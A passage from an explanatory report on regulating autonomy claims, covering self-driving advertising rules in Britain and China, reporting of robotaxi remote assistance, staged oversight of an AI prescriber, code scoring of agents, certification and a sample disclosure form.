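| Result by December 2026 | Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing there | None yet, as the rules start on 7 January 2027 | Repeated warnings and a one-year enforcement campaign |

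California's approach worked slowly. The Tesla case took almost five years, and the company sold cars there throughout.

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), the British government can reserve certain terms for vehicles that it has authorised to drive themselves, which avoids a long argument about what each advertisement meant. Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026) lists the eight terms the government chose in July 2026: "automated", "automated driving", "autonomous", "autonomous driving", "drive autonomously", "drive itself", "driverless" and "self-driving". Tesla's American sales page says its car can "drive itself almost anywhere" under supervision. Using that sentence to sell an unauthorised car in Britain would probably be an offence, despite the mention of supervision. One defence is that nobody could reasonably have taken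 the term to refer to automation, but this hardly applies to a car that steers itself.

Sellers can easily get round a list of restricted words. They may still describe a single feature as "autonomous emergency braking", as long as they don't suggest that the whole car drives itself. "Autopilot", the name at issue in California, is not on the list, and neither are "robotaxi" and "AI driver". Connected Automated Driving's *New regulation to protect terms used to describe self-driving vehicles* says the last two will fall under a second, broader offence, which covers any business communication likely to confuse drivers about whether an unauthorised vehicle can travel "autonomously, safely and legally".

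For this second offence, the Act requires courts to assume that an unauthorised vehicle cannot do so. A company therefore can't defend its advertisement by proving that the car drives well. This spares prosecutors a technical dispute in which the company would hold most of the evidence, but a true claim about an unauthorised car could be illegal. That may be a practical problem in early 2027, because much of the authorisation system still awaits further legislation, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

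The Act applies more broadly than most advertising rules. Someone can commit either offence from anywhere in the world, and company officers can also be guilty if they consented to the offence or allowed it through neglect. A chief executive's post from Texas could in principle be an offence if it promoted the car to an audience likely to include British drivers. But the transport secretary generally has to go to court to punish anyone. The competition authority can act without going to court under separate consumer law and impose penalties of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, so it may be the more important enforcer.

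The Act's marketing sections do not cover remote staff. Once a robotaxi is authorised, its operator may call it "driverless" without mentioning the people who advise it.

In April 2025, China's industry ministry told nearly 60 representatives of carmakers to stop using "smart driving" and "autonomous driving" in advertisements for driver assistance, according to a meeting transcript that an attendee confirmed to Reuters (*China bans 'smart' and 'autonomous' driving terms from vehicle ads*, 2025). The ministry's public statement was less specific, telling companies to explain the systems' limits without exaggeration or false advertising (Xiao, *Chinese Regulator Forbids Carmakers From Overhyping Smart Driving Features*, 2025). A police research centre warned that offenders could be fined five to ten times the advertising fee or lose their business licence, according to a report carried by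 bbc.bm.

In August 2025 the ministry and the market regulator proposed a written ban on names that could make buyers think driver assistance was autonomous driving, China Daily reported. At a meeting in October 2026, four authorities told more than 30 carmakers that misleading promotion was prohibited and that they must not show functions in scenes that break traffic law (Global Times' *Four Chinese authorities urge over 30 major automakers to strengthen testing* (2026)). The meeting followed an investigation into broken brake-pedal brackets, so advertising was only part of its purpose. Still, the repeated message suggests that the first warning had limited effect.

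Besides banning bad advertisements, a draft notice from the same four authorities would require makers to tell buyers truthfully about a new design's limits and how they tested it, and would bar them from concealing technical limitations in the manual, ifeng reported that month. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide compiled with the help of language models, says that the Supreme People's Court issued guidance in September on remedies for buyers misled about a car's level of automation.

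China's most promising rule regulates what the car does. From 1 January 2027, new models with Level 2 systems must meet a national standard before they can go on sale. Gasgoo's *Mandatory NOA Standards Loom* (2026) explains that the standard replaces invented grades such as "L2.9" with three classes: basic single-lane, basic multi-lane and navigation-assisted. Whatever the maker calls the system, the car must monitor its driver and lock the system for at least 30 minutes after repeated violations. But the standard applies to newly approved models, and about 61 million passenger cars in China already had Level 2 functions by August.

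Some carmakers have gone further than the law requires by agreeing to pay for accidents. In May 2026, BYD offered a one-year guarantee covering the city navigation functions of its better driver-assistance systems. Buyers can learn more from this guarantee than from an advertising adjective, because BYD loses money if it is wrong about its software. After a similar guarantee for automatic parking, the share of owners using that feature rose from 21% to 93%, with almost no accidents. On a busy street, though, a driver who feels covered might watch less carefully. Gasgoo notes that the guarantee depends on "compliant use".

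### What regulators learn about remote staff

American companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator. They reported 927 in the year before a June 2026 hearing, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Outsiders learned from such reports that some Tesla robotaxis had crashed while people were driving them remotely. But companies don't have to file a crash report when remote staff help a car and it doesn't crash, however often that happens.

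Texas tightened its rules in 2026 after robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) lists licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets. These measures deal more with permission to operate and behaviour in emergencies than with routine remote help.

California's rules of April 2026 set licensing qualifications, permit requirements and training for remote drivers and assistants, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must also report every "immobilisation" to the DMV. An immobilisation occurs when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until someone collects it or drives it, on the spot or remotely. The report includes how long the car was stopped, what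 the company tried first and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle.

The department previously learned of these stops only from social media and the news, as it did when Waymo cars halted in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025.

Companies do not have to report advice. They must report when a remote driver moves a stranded car, but not when a remote assistant answers a question and the car then drives on by itself, even if the answer was wrong. Companies will therefore prefer to classify help as advice. Waymo's unused 2 mph tool shows how hard it can be to distinguish advice from driving.

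Some Chinese cities regulate the number of staff instead. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* says that Shanghai's rules for testing and demonstrations require one remote safety officer per car by default, but allow up to three cars per officer with approval. At three cars per officer, Waymo's fleet of 3,000 would need 1,000 people on duty instead of about 70. The jobs may differ, since a safety officer may have to watch continuously while Waymo's staff answer requests. A ratio is easy to inspect, but it wouldn't change as the software improved unless officials revised it.

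None of these American or Chinese rules requires companies to publish how often their remote staff help. After seven companies refused to give Senator Markey this rate, he wrote to NHTSA on 31 March 2026 asking for an investigation. In the letter, Markey (2026) accepted that remote assistants "are not inherently unsafe" and may be a useful backup, but argued that the companies' secrecy raised doubts about how autonomous their cars were. NHTSA does not appear to have opened one. In July its administrator said the agency was removing barriers, developing guidance and enforcing existing rules while it writes performance requirements (ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026)). Markey also announced plans for a bill with reporting requirements (Office of Senator Markey (2026)).

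### The case for keeping the rate private

Robotaxi companies say that publishing how often their cars get remote help would mislead the public and inform competitors. California's experience lends some support to the first argument. For years, companies testing cars there had to report disengagements, which are times when the software or a test driver switched off the automated system. The DMV dropped the requirement in 2026 because, in its view, the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The reports included precautionary takeovers as well as dangerous failures.

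Suppose one company tells its test drivers to take over near every school and has 50 disengagements in 1,000 miles. A second company tells its drivers to wait until something looks dangerous and has five over the same distance. The first company looks ten times worse but may well be testing more safely. If journalists rank the companies by disengagement rate, the first has a reason to tell its drivers to wait too. Publishing how often cars receive remote help could similarly discourage a company from letting its cars request remote help in uncertain situations.

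This is a good argument against ranking companies by a raw count but a weaker one for publishing nothing, because the DMV replaced disengagements with narrower measures. A company must now report each time a test driver takes over because a malfunction has stopped the system from driving reliably. Industry comments had favoured this measure, which leaves companies to judge what counts as a malfunction. Companies must also report when a test vehicle brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 m/s, on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more. This measure leaves less to judgement because a computer can find those events in the car's log.

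Regulators could also collect rates of remote help without publishing each company's figure. China does something similar for driver assistance. CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission* describes a February 2025 notice that requires quarterly reports on how many hours and miles people drive with the system on, and how often it switches itself off after a failure or at the edge of its operating domain. Officials can use these figures to calculate how often the system switches itself off per hour or mile. But the count may not include cases where the software misses a red light, even if the driver brakes in time.

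Confidential reporting to a regulator or publication after a year's delay could address Waymo's worry about competitors, though neither would suit a company concerned mainly about embarrassment.

### Software sellers have fewer duties

Most companies selling AI software do not have to report human involvement. The law mainly punishes false statements. American regulators acted against Presto under securities law because it had published an automation rate that left out its own workers, and the charges against Nate's founder concern what he told investors. Consumer law likewise bans misleading claims to the public. A company that never mentions automation rates is much harder to accuse, so these laws can encourage companies to be vague as well as honest.

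The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires more for uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding the system's limits, overriding its output and stopping it. The Act also includes a warning about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but it doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. An employer could give a trained reviewer a stop button and 500 applications a day, which would leave little time to find mistakes in each one.

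The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Many business agents, including ordinary customer service agents, are not on the high-risk list.

A regulator could instead tie what an AI may do to how closely people supervise it. Suppose a state let an AI prescribe mild skin treatments without a doctor's visit, in three stages:

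| Patients | What the physician does | What an error could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription beforehand | Reach the patient only if the physician misses it |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards | Reach the patient before the physician sees it |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | Go unnoticed if it is not in the sample |

The seller could truthfully advertise prescriptions without a doctor's visit at every stage, even though a doctor would approve each prescription in the first stage. The advertisement would omit that approval, but the public could read about it in the published rule.

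These numbers are small, which would be acceptable mainly because the treatments are mild. If physicians found no mistakes among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. After 500 patients with no mistakes, that maximum would fall to 0.6%. Weekly samples can also miss a decline in accuracy for some time. If the AI started making one mistake in every 100 prescriptions and a physician checked ten a week, the physician would find a mistake in only about one week in ten.

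All this assumes that the physician notices when a prescription is wrong. The state could test this by adding a few wrong prescriptions to the queue and stopping them before they reached anyone. It could also make each stage depend on the number of errors found, not just the number of patients treated.

### Scoring the code

Regulators could also score an agent's code for possible impact and built-in oversight, as *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes. The paper tries this on applications built with AutoGen, a framework for writing agents.

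A hypothetical refund agent would score higher on impact because its code lets it pay customers, and higher on oversight because the code requires approval for any refund above $50. A regulator could compare these scores with an advertisement for "fully autonomous refunds" and ask about the approval step.

A company that wanted to look closely supervised could cheat in several ways:

- It could keep the approval step in the code but raise the limit to $5,000 in a settings file that the scorer never sees.
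- It could send approval requests to another AI model, or to an employee who has three seconds for each.
- It could let the agent split a $200 refund into four payments of $50.

A company that wanted its agent to look autonomous could remove the approval step from the code and have contractors check payments in a separate system. Nate's workers might not have appeared in an agent's code either. Code scoring is therefore useful as an inexpensive first check of what an agent could do, but somebody still has to compare the code with payrolls and activity logs.

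### Outside certification

Under certification, an independent body would test a product and state how much autonomy it can handle. Feng and colleagues, who devised the five levels for software agents, suggest certificates that set the highest level at which an agent may operate. Britain's authorisation of self-driving vehicles is a form of certification, and its marketing law works only because officials, not sellers, decide who may use the restricted terms.

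A company could fool a certifier during the test, as Nate allegedly fooled investors who tried its app, so the certifier should buy the product through an ordinary account, without warning, and inspect the staff rosters for the hours of the test. If companies pay the certifier's fee, they might look for a lenient one, so a regulator should assign the certifier.

Companies could also mislead people about what a certificate covers. A company could get a robot certified for one flat warehouse and then advertise it as certified without saying where, or get one version of the software certified and ship another. China partly addresses the software problem for cars. CMS reports that a maker needs approval before releasing an update that changes a car's main technical parameters. But a new AI model might make the car behave very differently without changing any of those parameters.

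Test mileage can also sound more reassuring than it is. California requires ordinary-sized driverless cars to complete 50,000 miles at each stage of testing. Doing so without a crash would show, with 95% confidence, only that a car crashes less than once every 17,000 miles or so. In the IIHS study of Waymo, human drivers had a police-reportable crash about every 246,000 miles. The DMV also requires a structured safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the vehicle is safe, and most of the support for a car's safety has to come from that document.

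### A sample disclosure form

A useful disclosure would be short enough for a buyer to read and specific enough for an inspector to check. This one has six items, filled in for the invented warehouse robot advertised as "fully autonomous". The supplier would update it whenever the software or staffing changed.

| Item | Answer for the warehouse robot | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Task and operating domain | Carries shelves on a flat, fenced floor with markers; stops if anyone opens the gate | Compare the manual with the site |
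| 2. Work that people do | Picking, scanning and packing, three of the seven steps in filling an order | Watch a full shift |
| 3. People watching or on call | One supervisor for 50 robots and one remote worker | Read the staff rosters, including contractors' |
| 4. How often people step in | One trip in 40, or ten an hour, for about three minutes each; every case needed a person to free the robot | Recount a sample from the full log |
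| 5. Share of errors that people catch | 17 of 20 faults planted by an outside tester | Repeat the test without warning |
| 6. What happens if nobody helps, and who pays | The robot stops and waits; the warehouse pays for objects left on the floor, the supplier for software faults | Disconnect the remote worker during a trial, and read the contract |
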